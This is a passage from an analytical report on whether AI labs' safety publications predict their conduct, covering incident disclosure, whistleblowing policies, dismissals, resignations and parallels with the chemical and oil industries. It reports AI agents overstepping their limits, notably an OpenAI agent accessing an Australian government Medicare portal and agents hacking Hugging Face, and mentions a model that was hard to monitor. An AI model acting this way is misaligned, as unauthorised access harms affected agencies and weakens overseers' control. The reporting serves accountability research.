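The breach was a security failure because the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and the company had not contained it well enough to keep it out of a government system. OpenAI then took up to 54 days to notice the breach, which was a monitoring failure. The reporting failure covers only the 29 days or more between recording the incident and sending the email, because OpenAI could not report the breach before it knew about it.

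OpenAI also chose a poor way to report the incident. It wrote to an address for security tips from the public, where the message sat unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The government took until 19 September to inform its own senior officials, so it was responsible for about nine of the 92 days that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

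The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information, or deleted anything. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI later named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June.

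In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and conceded that it should have responded better. The company promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local task force. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee in October and described new controls on agents.

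Although it came late, the disclosure is some of the better evidence in OpenAI's favour. Services Australia did not know about the breach until OpenAI told it, and might never have found out. Telling the agency led to a public apology, a parliamentary hearing and more support for an Australian AI safety law. A company interested only in its reputation would have been tempted to stay silent, as OpenAI did in 2023. But the Hugging Face incident had already drawn attention to OpenAI's agents, and being caught hiding a breach of a government system would have been far worse for the company than admitting it.

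### What labs have promised to report

Written policies on incidents can at least be compared. The table uses evidence the Future of Life Institute collected up to 3 June 2026, before the Medicare breach.

| Company | Safety papers | Commitment to notify governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Has procedures for detecting serious incidents and reporting them by legal deadlines |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | Aims to share information if a model poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety |
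| OpenAI | 28 | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
| Meta | 9 | Will give authorities summaries of risks from internal use, "as appropriate" |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | No company policy listed; Chinese law requires reports, mainly about unlawful content |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0 | As for Alibaba Cloud |
| xAI, Mistral | 0 | None found |

The two labs with the most papers have some of the clearest commitments, but OpenAI is an exception. It told the Institute that it had no policy for reporting incidents, then published 19 incident reports within months. The lack of a policy was a reasonable sign that OpenAI might be slow to tell an affected government about an incident, but a poor predictor of how much it would eventually disclose.

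A company without a policy can still have legal duties to report incidents. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which companies report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days after discovery to report a "critical safety incident", and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both state laws define such incidents narrowly. The theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

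Few of the incidents described here would clearly have met those definitions. Even the theft of a lab's best model would count only once someone was hurt or it led to another kind of catastrophe. If a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before it did.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum said in February 2026 that its members had done so, but it didn't say which members or what the information was about. The sharing may improve security, but outsiders can't use it to compare the labs.

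### Whether the labs can be ranked

These cases involve seven of the Institute's nine companies, with paper counts from 0 to 46. Whether a lab has had a known incident is therefore almost useless for predicting how much safety research it publishes. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are not on the list, but that may only be because fewer English-speaking reporters and security researchers are looking at them.

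Ranking the incidents by severity doesn't work either. xAI's key leak involved a more elementary mistake than the theft from OpenAI's forum, but it may have caused less damage. Anthropic exposed files about its plans, and DeepSeek exposed a database with information about its users. Any ranking would mostly reflect which kinds of harm the person ranking them cared about. The most serious incidents may also be missing. Several national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

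Visibility bias is especially strong for OpenAI's 2026 cases. The company's retrospective search covered billions of training and testing runs, according to Information Age. A lab that never ran such a search would have no such cases on record, even if its agents had behaved worse. Counting incident reports would therefore penalise OpenAI for searching and publishing what it found. The 19 cases can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour, since OpenAI decides which cases to publish.

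OpenAI's history is a little more informative. It kept a theft quiet in 2023 but reported its agents' misbehaviour in 2026, and between the two it began publishing many more safety papers a year. Growing concern about safety might explain both changes, though it may explain little of the change in disclosure. New laws had taken effect by 2026, the Hugging Face incident had made silence riskier, and the theft and the misbehaviour were different kinds of incident.

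Comparing labs by their delays in disclosing incidents would be fairer than comparing incident counts, because a lab that looks harder for incidents wouldn't automatically score worse. The useful measure is the time between a lab's discovery of an incident and its first message to the people affected. This was at least 29 days for the Medicare breach. For xAI's first leaked key, the comparable delay, between a warning to an employee and the key's removal, was about two months. Two figures from different kinds of incident aren't enough to rank labs, and labs rarely publish the dates needed to calculate more.

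## How labs treat employees who object

People familiar with the work of OpenAI's safety team told a reporter that the company had refused the team's requests for computing power, which is how outsiders know about the refusals. Employees are often the only people who can compare what a lab publishes with what it does. A lab that silences or punishes them therefore also hides evidence about the rest of its conduct.

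### What the written policies promise

The Future of Life Institute scores companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, including whether staff can report anonymously and whether the company promises feedback within three months. The Institute took most of the items from international standards, including the EU's directive on whistleblowing, and added four about AI. It gives each item between 0 and 10 points, with 0 for missing information.

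| Company | Safety papers | Policy score out of 10 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 5.6 | Answers to the Institute's survey |
| OpenAI | 28 | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 9 | 4.7 | Published harassment policy and survey answers |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | 0.5 | Alibaba's code of ethics |
| xAI | 0 | 1.0 | Answers to an earlier survey |
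| Mistral | 0 | 0.5 | A brief public statement |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0 | 0.0 | None found |

Paper counts and policy scores have a rank correlation of 0.90, calculated the same way as for the governance grades. The four companies with the most papers are in the same order on both lists.

The order at the top depends on how the items are weighted. The overall scores match an average of five groups of items, so each of the four AI items counts twice as much as each of the eight items on reporting channels. If every item counted equally, Google would have 171 points out of 290, Anthropic 170 and OpenAI 169. The three labs are effectively tied, so this correlation, like the one for governance grades, comes mostly from the gap between companies that disclose a lot and those that disclose little. Z.ai, for example, answered the survey but skipped the questions about whistleblowing, so it may have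 a policy despite scoring zero.

The law also affects these scores. California's SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give staff who report concerns anonymously a monthly update on the company's response. OpenAI revised its policy in January 2026, the month the law took effect, and Anthropic revised its own in February. Some of what these policies promise is therefore required of any large developer in California.

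Scores on individual items can be more useful than the totals. All nine companies scored zero on monitoring for retaliation against whistleblowers in the year after an investigation. Meta also scored zero on whether it states that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing, while Anthropic and Google scored 9 and OpenAI 7.

The reviewers, who had each company's record as well as its policy, found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The Institute knew of no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic between the summer 2025 edition and June 2026. Three labs with nearly identical policy scores therefore had quite different records.

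### Agreements not to criticise the company

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been using exit agreements to keep former employees quiet. The agreements barred signers from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreements existed. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's account.

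OpenAI employees had a strong reason to sign the non-disparagement agreement. Piper, quoted in Futurism, explained that anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people this was probably worth millions of dollars. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, traces the practice back to at least 2017 and adds that OpenAI threatened to stop people from selling their equity.

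Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then reported that his signature was on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. But a threat like this works even if the company never carries it out, so never having taken anyone's equity is only a partial defence.

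On 23 May, about a week after the first report, OpenAI began releasing former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company released most former employees and promised not to cancel any vested equity. Outsiders couldn't easily check who was left out, since those people still couldn't talk about it.

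The episode looks like decoupling if Altman is right that he didn't know, but it looks more like safetywashing if senior leaders did. Either way, OpenAI kept the practice for at least seven years and acted quickly once it became public.

Because of the agreements, the lack of criticism from former employees before May 2024 is very weak evidence that OpenAI behaved well in those years. Those who stayed silent may have had no criticisms, or may have had millions of dollars at stake.

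OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses, except where the employee and the company have agreed not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict what staff tell the public, but not what they tell regulators.

Anthropic, the lab with the most safety papers, also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and some of those agreements seem to have been secret too. There is no public evidence that it threatened anyone's vested equity, which makes its version considerably less coercive than OpenAI's. Anthropic publicly renounced the clauses in July 2024, two months after OpenAI's practice became a scandal.

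Meta is still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir called *Careless People*. Meta argued that the book violated the agreement, which she had signed on leaving, and won an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. In 2026 her lawyer said the restrictions also stopped him from promoting the book.

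Although she signed the contract and an arbitrator upheld it, Meta could have chosen not to enforce it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with theirs in 2024. The Institute also notes that US labour authorities had found some of Meta's earlier confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegally broad. Meta's overall policy score is less than a point below OpenAI's, but its zero for exceptions to such agreements fits this history much better.

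In June 2024, soon after the dispute over OpenAI's agreements, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked labs in an open letter, "A Right to Warn", for stronger protection for staff who raise concerns about risk.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly for leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said the "leak" was a safety planning document that he had shared with outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He had earlier warned OpenAI's board about security, and he said the company reprimanded him for doing so. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

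In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned feature for erotic conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as the reason, an allegation Beiermeister told The Wall Street Journal was false. Outsiders can't tell whether the allegation was true, or whether it was a pretext. The Institute's reviewers counted the case against OpenAI, but it is weak evidence on its own.

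The best-documented case is from autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three researchers who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said on 1 October that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Their accounts of what they had done differ a good deal:

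- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to examine how its agents hacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports his claim that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, for example through their written reasoning. The letter states that board members and top executives knew about this work and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
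- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. Wang says that she had asked the IT department to remove this access, that it failed to do so, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

They also denied being the source of a September news article about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

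OpenAI rejected this, saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini there had been a number of violations but did not disclose them, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

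The three employees have given specific accounts that outsiders could check against emails and written policies, while OpenAI has given only general ones. The company may have good reasons to withhold details, including the privacy of the people involved. Korbak and colleagues also write that OpenAI was still developing its internal rules for the investigation during the investigation itself. If so, even a well-meaning employee could have broken a rule that was unclear.

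Their letter also contains some evidence in OpenAI's favour. It describes a company where, until the firings, staff could disagree openly and managers encouraged them to consult outside experts. It also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, named after a term Wang coined. People who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter their former employer, so this description of the earlier culture is fairly credible.

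The disputes over Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni all concern what safety researchers may share with people outside the company. A lab that takes insider theft seriously has to limit what its staff share, and it will sometimes dismiss people for breaking those limits. The same rules also make it easy to remove a critic. A single dismissal could therefore count in a lab's favor on security and against it on tolerance of dissent, which is another reason not to expect a lab that does well on one kind of safety conduct to do well on the others.

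Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to reduce METR's access, although Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. If OpenAI keeps that promise and publishes clear rules for working with outsiders, its explanation for the dismissal will become more plausible.

### Dismissals at Google and Alibaba

In Google's best-known case, Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, left in December 2020 during a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. The Future of Life Institute describes a wider history of Google dismissing employees after they raised ethical or scientific objections, and often presenting the dismissals as security matters or academic disagreements.

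In a more recent case, an AI engineer of Palestinian heritage at Google DeepMind filed a claim with a British employment tribunal, alleging that Google had unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies that it fired him for his opinions.

These cases show that employing people to study the harms of AI doesn't prevent bitter disputes when staff object to the company's own plans. They don't show how Google DeepMind would treat a researcher who wanted to delay a dangerous model, because Gebru's paper was about the effects of language models on society and the engineer's objection was about a customer.

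In 2021 an Alibaba employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager but later fired her too, saying she had spread false information and damaged its reputation. It also dismissed ten colleagues who had publicised the case internally. The case did not involve AI, so it is strong evidence about how the parent company treated people who embarrassed it, but weaker evidence about how its AI division would treat a safety researcher today.

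### Research that employees say companies held back

Some employees have objected to how their lab handles its own research. WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left amid concern that the company was reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. One, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them.

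Current and former Meta employees told Congress in September 2025 that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called this a false narrative built from selected examples, and said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety.

Neither case involves the kind of catastrophic risk covered in the papers the Institute counted. But if the employees are right, a company's published research partly reflects what its managers were willing to release, and outsiders who use it to judge how committed the company is would not see the unwelcome results. Meta's figure doesn't rule this out, because a company can approve many studies and still block the few that would damage it most.

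### Resignations by people who did the safety work

The people who produced a lab's safety research are the most relevant witnesses, since they know both the research and how the company responded to it. When Jan Leike left OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint that the team had struggled to get computing power, which other sources confirmed, is some of the best insider evidence about any lab.

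Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher who left that spring, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle human-level AI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although he expected this to cost him his equity. His willingness to lose it suggests that he probably believed what he said, but it isn't evidence that he was right.

David Robinson's resignation is even more directly relevant to whether system cards predict conduct. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and left after three and a half years. He wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. In an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety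 lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he called the company's culture broken.

Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's method of releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

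That reply doesn't address the objection, because Robinson considered steady improvement in response to failures inadequate. A defender of OpenAI could answer that nobody can find every fault in advance, and that small failures now may prevent large ones later. People can reasonably disagree about this. But Robinson, who led the writing of the reports, did not think OpenAI was careful enough, and someone who read only the reports would have had trouble guessing this.

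Anthropic has had public departures too. Mrinank Sharma left its safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon resigned in September, and his post drew far more attention.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He was therefore not one of the people producing Anthropic's safety research. His main worry was AI that can improve itself. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI and accused both of caring more about beating each other than about acting responsibly.

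Coxon was unusually well placed to compare the two labs because he had worked at both, but he criticised them for the same thing. His resignation is therefore a reason to worry about the industry, but it helps little in choosing between a lab with 46 papers and one with 28. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. As with Kokotajlo, the sacrifice makes it more believable that he holds the views he states.

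*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not have a plan yet. He and Coxon differed mostly on what to do, since Hubinger kept working there.

Hubinger's reply is modest evidence in Anthropic's favour. He is a senior employee who agreed in public with one of the company's harshest critics, and he probably wouldn't have done so if he had expected Anthropic to punish him. However, firing him at that moment would have been a public-relations disaster, and a junior employee might not have had the same freedom. His reply also makes Anthropic's research less reassuring. Its 46 papers show that the lab works on the problem, but Hubinger, who is in charge of much of that work, doesn't think the lab has a plan for solving it.

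### What resignations can show

People who resign from a lab in protest tend to be more worried than their colleagues and more willing to accept publicity, and they can afford to leave. Their resignations show that some well-informed people found the lab's conduct unacceptable, but they don't show how many of those who stayed would agree.

Counting resignations also makes labs that hire many safety researchers look worse. Suppose one in 50 safety researchers at every lab resigns in public protest each year, regardless of the lab's conduct. A lab with 300 safety researchers would have six protest resignations a year, while a lab with ten would have one every five years. The smaller lab would look much more harmonious only because it employed fewer people likely to object. xAI, which apparently has no real safety team, could easily have few protest resignations for this reason.

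Publicity is an even worse measure than a simple count. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), while Leike's had 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million in its first two days. Fortune considered Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. Leike had led a safety team and could describe how OpenAI treated it, so his post was better evidence about a particular lab than Coxon's.

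What a resignation says is more useful than how many people read it. Outsiders should give more weight to someone who saw the conduct directly, described it specifically enough to check, and had other witnesses to support the account. Leike's complaint about computing power meets all three conditions. Robinson had excellent access, but his criticism of the culture is harder to verify. Coxon's prediction about self-improving AI is an argument that outsiders can assess without knowing anything about Anthropic.

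An anonymous staff survey would avoid much of the selection problem. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of a lab's staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but it lists no such survey for any of the nine companies. A lab with a healthy culture could easily publish one, although a lab that controlled the survey could choose the questions and withhold an embarrassing result.

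When the most worried employees leave, the remaining staff are on average more comfortable with the company's conduct, so the lab may have fewer internal disputes even if it behaves as before. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. If many did, those labs would probably publish less safety research and would have fewer employees able to notice misconduct and willing to report it.

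## What larger studies of other industries found

With nine AI companies, researchers can detect only a very strong link between research and conduct. Even if two measures were unrelated, a sample of nine would show a correlation stronger than about 0.67, positive or negative, one time in 20 by chance. With 1,500 companies, that threshold falls to about 0.05. Some older industries have that many companies and many years of results, so researchers can detect weaker links there than they can among AI labs.

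The large studies cover voluntary pledges, which resemble safety frameworks, and the good and bad conduct that ratings agencies record. None of them counts safety papers. The closest parallel to a lab's research comes from one oil company, ExxonMobil, which published sound climate science while its advertisements cast doubt on that science.

### Pledges in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety standards, in October 1989. The industry's reputation had been falling for years, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members agreed to ten principles, including one on supporting research into the effects of their products, and to six codes with more than 100 management practices.

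The codes prescribed activities but not results. A member had to work on reducing waste, for example, but decided for itself by how much. Members assessed their own progress. When *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked, the association had not expelled any member for falling short. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The AI labs' safety frameworks have a similar weakness, because each lab sets its own thresholds and mostly judges for itself whether it has met them.

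King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated what a facility of a given size in a given part of the industry normally emitted. A facility's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, so large plants didn't look worse simply for being large.

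Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the programme, as were large and well-known ones. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, though only by about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) in yearly improvement. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which companies cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members.

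The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weak. When King and Lenox compared each company before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study looked only at toxic emissions, so members might have done better on accidents or on managing their suppliers. But it found no evidence that joining helped, and an outsider who took membership as a sign of a cleaner company would have been wrong on average.

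Self-regulation seems to work better with enforcement behind it. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the researcher Joseph Rees credited with reducing the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. The institute twice shared its assessments with the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. However, nuclear companies were also few and competed less with each other, so enforcement may not explain all of the difference.

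Responsible Care later changed. Its defenders pointed to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programmes often use outside checks, and that they rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. He added that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had helped Responsible Care improve. None of this shows how much the new checks reduced pollution.

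AI labs face some of the same incentives. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that a whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others. A serious accident at one AI lab would probably damage the reputations of all of them. The outside audits that Illinois's SB 315 requires are closer to the nuclear industry's arrangement than the White House commitments were.

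### Good deeds and bad ones in the same companies

Studies of corporate social responsibility cover a much wider range of behaviour than one pledge. Kotchen and Moon (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, examined 2,914 publicly traded US companies from 1991 to 2005, using about 80 yes-or-no ratings from the research firm KLD. They counted strengths, such as generous giving or recycling, separately from concerns, such as hazardous waste or safety controversies. They tested whether more concerns in one year predicted more strengths in the next.

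Kotchen and Moon found that when a company's concerns (the harm it does) rose by one standard deviation, its strengths (its good deeds) rose by 0.10 standard deviations the following year. When they compared companies with each other, the figure was 0.15. Both links are weak, but if good deeds were a sign of good conduct, strengths would fall as concerns rose. Kotchen and Moon's explanation is that companies do good to offset the harm they do.

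More concerns about a company's governance, such as excessive executive pay, led to more strengths in five other areas, including the environment and employee relations, but not in governance itself. An AI lab that behaved like this might respond to criticism of how it treats dissenters by publishing more safety research, without treating them any better.

Publicity could also explain the link. When a company is in the news, people notice more of its good and bad deeds, so both counts can rise even if the company isn't trying to compensate for anything. Kotchen and Moon found a stronger link in industries they thought were under more public scrutiny, which fits either explanation. They called the relationship causal in their working paper, but the word doesn't appear in the abstract of the version they published in 2012.

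Kotchen and Moon also describe a more direct test. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009) compared KLD's environmental ratings with companies' emissions and compliance records. KLD's "concerns" summarised past environmental performance well, but its "strengths" had no predictive value. This suggests that outsiders can learn more from a lab's record of breaches and broken promises than from its record of good works, though visibility bias makes the first record less reliable for AI labs.

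Kotchen and Moon looked at good deeds that followed bad ones. In moral licensing, the bad deeds follow the good ones, and Ormiston and Wong (2013) found some evidence of this among 49 companies from the 2002 Fortune 500. Companies that had behaved more responsibly went on to behave more irresponsibly. According to Nealon's University of California press release, there was roughly one negative action for every five positive ones, and the tendency was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image. The sample included only companies whose chief executives had received a fair amount of press coverage, which makes it less representative of companies in general but more like the leading AI labs.

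*Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, by Perkins, Liu and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in 7,412 observations from a larger set of companies. They estimated a target for each company from its own past scores and those of its competitors. Companies above their target tended to do less good or more harm the following year, while companies below it tended to improve.

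Luck could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a company's true score is always 60, but it is measured at random as 55 or 65. After a 65, the next score will be 60 on average, so the company will seem to have slackened. After a 55, it will seem to have made an effort. Perkins and colleagues also ran experiments on how managers think. These supported the psychological explanation and don't have the same problem, although a decision in an experiment has much smaller consequences than one at a company.

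The effect was weaker at companies with many short-term investors, whose demands leave managers less freedom, according to the paper's supplementary document. That fits the idea that founder-run labs are more prone to moral licensing.

An experiment on employees provides stronger evidence of cause. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2017) hired more than 3,000 workers and introduced social responsibility into some of the jobs. This led 20% more workers to shirk their main duty, and further versions of the experiment pointed to moral licensing as the reason. But these workers cheated their own employer, whereas the worry about AI labs is that executives will excuse conduct that harms outsiders.

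The study most comparable to safety research is one of green technology by Chu and colleagues (2024). According to *Moral Licensing at the Top* (2026), it found that companies developing green technology may cut back on other kinds of social responsibility, particularly when their innovations win public recognition. By analogy, a lab widely praised for its safety papers might put less effort into security or incident reporting.

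Other studies have had mixed results on whether socially responsible companies also behave well in other ways. Kim and colleagues (2012) found that companies with better records on social responsibility published more reliable accounts. Prior and colleagues (2008) found managers using socially responsible activities to win support while manipulating their companies' earnings. Social responsibility probably goes with good conduct at some companies and compensates for bad conduct at others, which would help explain why the average effects are small.

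### How much raters disagree

Many of these results depend on ratings, and agencies often rate the same company differently. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in how the agencies measured the same things accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in what they measured for 38%, and differences in weighting for 6%.

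Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect in the agencies' scores. This makes it more plausible that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers let their opinion of a lab's research affect their governance grades. The Institute and SaferAI agreed far more closely than these agencies did, but the comparison covers only five companies, and the two relied partly on the same material.

KLD was one of the six agencies, so Kotchen and Moon might have got different results from another agency's ratings. However, a halo effect is unlikely to explain their main finding, which was that strengths rose with concerns. An agency that liked a company would tend to record more strengths and fewer concerns.

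### ExxonMobil's papers and advertisements

When journalists accused ExxonMobil of having hidden what it knew about climate change, the company said it had researched and discussed the risks openly throughout. As evidence, it pointed to a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles that its scientists had published since 1983. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) tested this defence by comparing 187 documents, including 36 advertorials (paid advertisements in the style of editorials) from The New York Times.

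They judged whether each document acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and caused by humans. They counted doubt as reasonable if it came before the UN's climate panel had settled the point, which they dated to 1990 for warming itself and 1995 for human responsibility. The two researchers independently coded 36 of the documents as a check and agreed on the overall position of 89% of them.

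| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed doubt. In 1997 Mobil told readers that the science was too uncertain to justify a plan that could throw economies into turmoil. In 2000 ExxonMobil illustrated an advertorial called "Unsettled Science" with temperature data from the Sargasso Sea. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist whose data it used, called this "very misleading" because the data described one part of the Atlantic, not the whole planet.

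The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the rule about reasonable doubt. Without that rule, only 3 of the 18 documents clearly acknowledged human-caused warming, while 11 both acknowledged and doubted it. The rule has much less effect on the difference between the peer-reviewed papers and the advertorials.

Supran and Oreskes accepted that the company's scientists had contributed to climate science. They concluded that the company had misled the public through its advertising, but did not claim that it had suppressed its research. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared global warming projections that the company's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, and on average they matched those of independent academic and government scientists.

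ExxonMobil disputed the 2017 study through one of its vice presidents, Vijay Swarup, in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020). According to Supran and Oreskes's *Reply to Comment* (2020), Swarup objected that they had examined less than 3% of the available advertorials and had blurred the distinction between Exxon and Mobil, which merged only in 1999. He also cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University. Supran and Oreskes complained that the comment didn't disclose ExxonMobil's payment for the review, but the payment doesn't by itself make the review wrong.

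The objection about the sample is weak because at most 4% of the companies' advertorials in The New York Times took any position on human-caused warming. Supran and Oreskes later extended their analysis to 1,448 advertisements and reached the same conclusion.

The objection about the merger is more serious. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, so a conflict between Exxon's papers and Mobil's advertorials before then doesn't show that either company contradicted itself. In an addendum, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that Mobil had its own access to mainstream climate science, and concluded that both companies had misled the public. Their evidence included a 1983 Mobil report that warned that burning fossil fuels could raise the earth's temperature. "Unsettled Science" avoids the problem because it appeared after the merger.

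Someone who read only ExxonMobil's papers would have learned a good deal about the climate but got the wrong idea about the company's advertising. The mismatch is consistent with decoupling between the scientists and the people who wrote the advertisements, while the later use of the papers as a defence looks more like safetywashing. This is a single company that researchers studied because it was already controversial, so the case can't show how common such mismatches are.

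### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

ExxonMobil's scientists published warnings about their company's products, as AI labs do about theirs. The companies differ more in what they tell the general public. ExxonMobil's advertorials cast doubt on the danger its scientists described, whereas some AI executives repeat their researchers' warnings and even go beyond them. Dario Amodei, for example, has put the chance of catastrophe at 25%. Sundar Pichai's remark that the biggest risk could be missing out is a little closer to ExxonMobil's advertorials.

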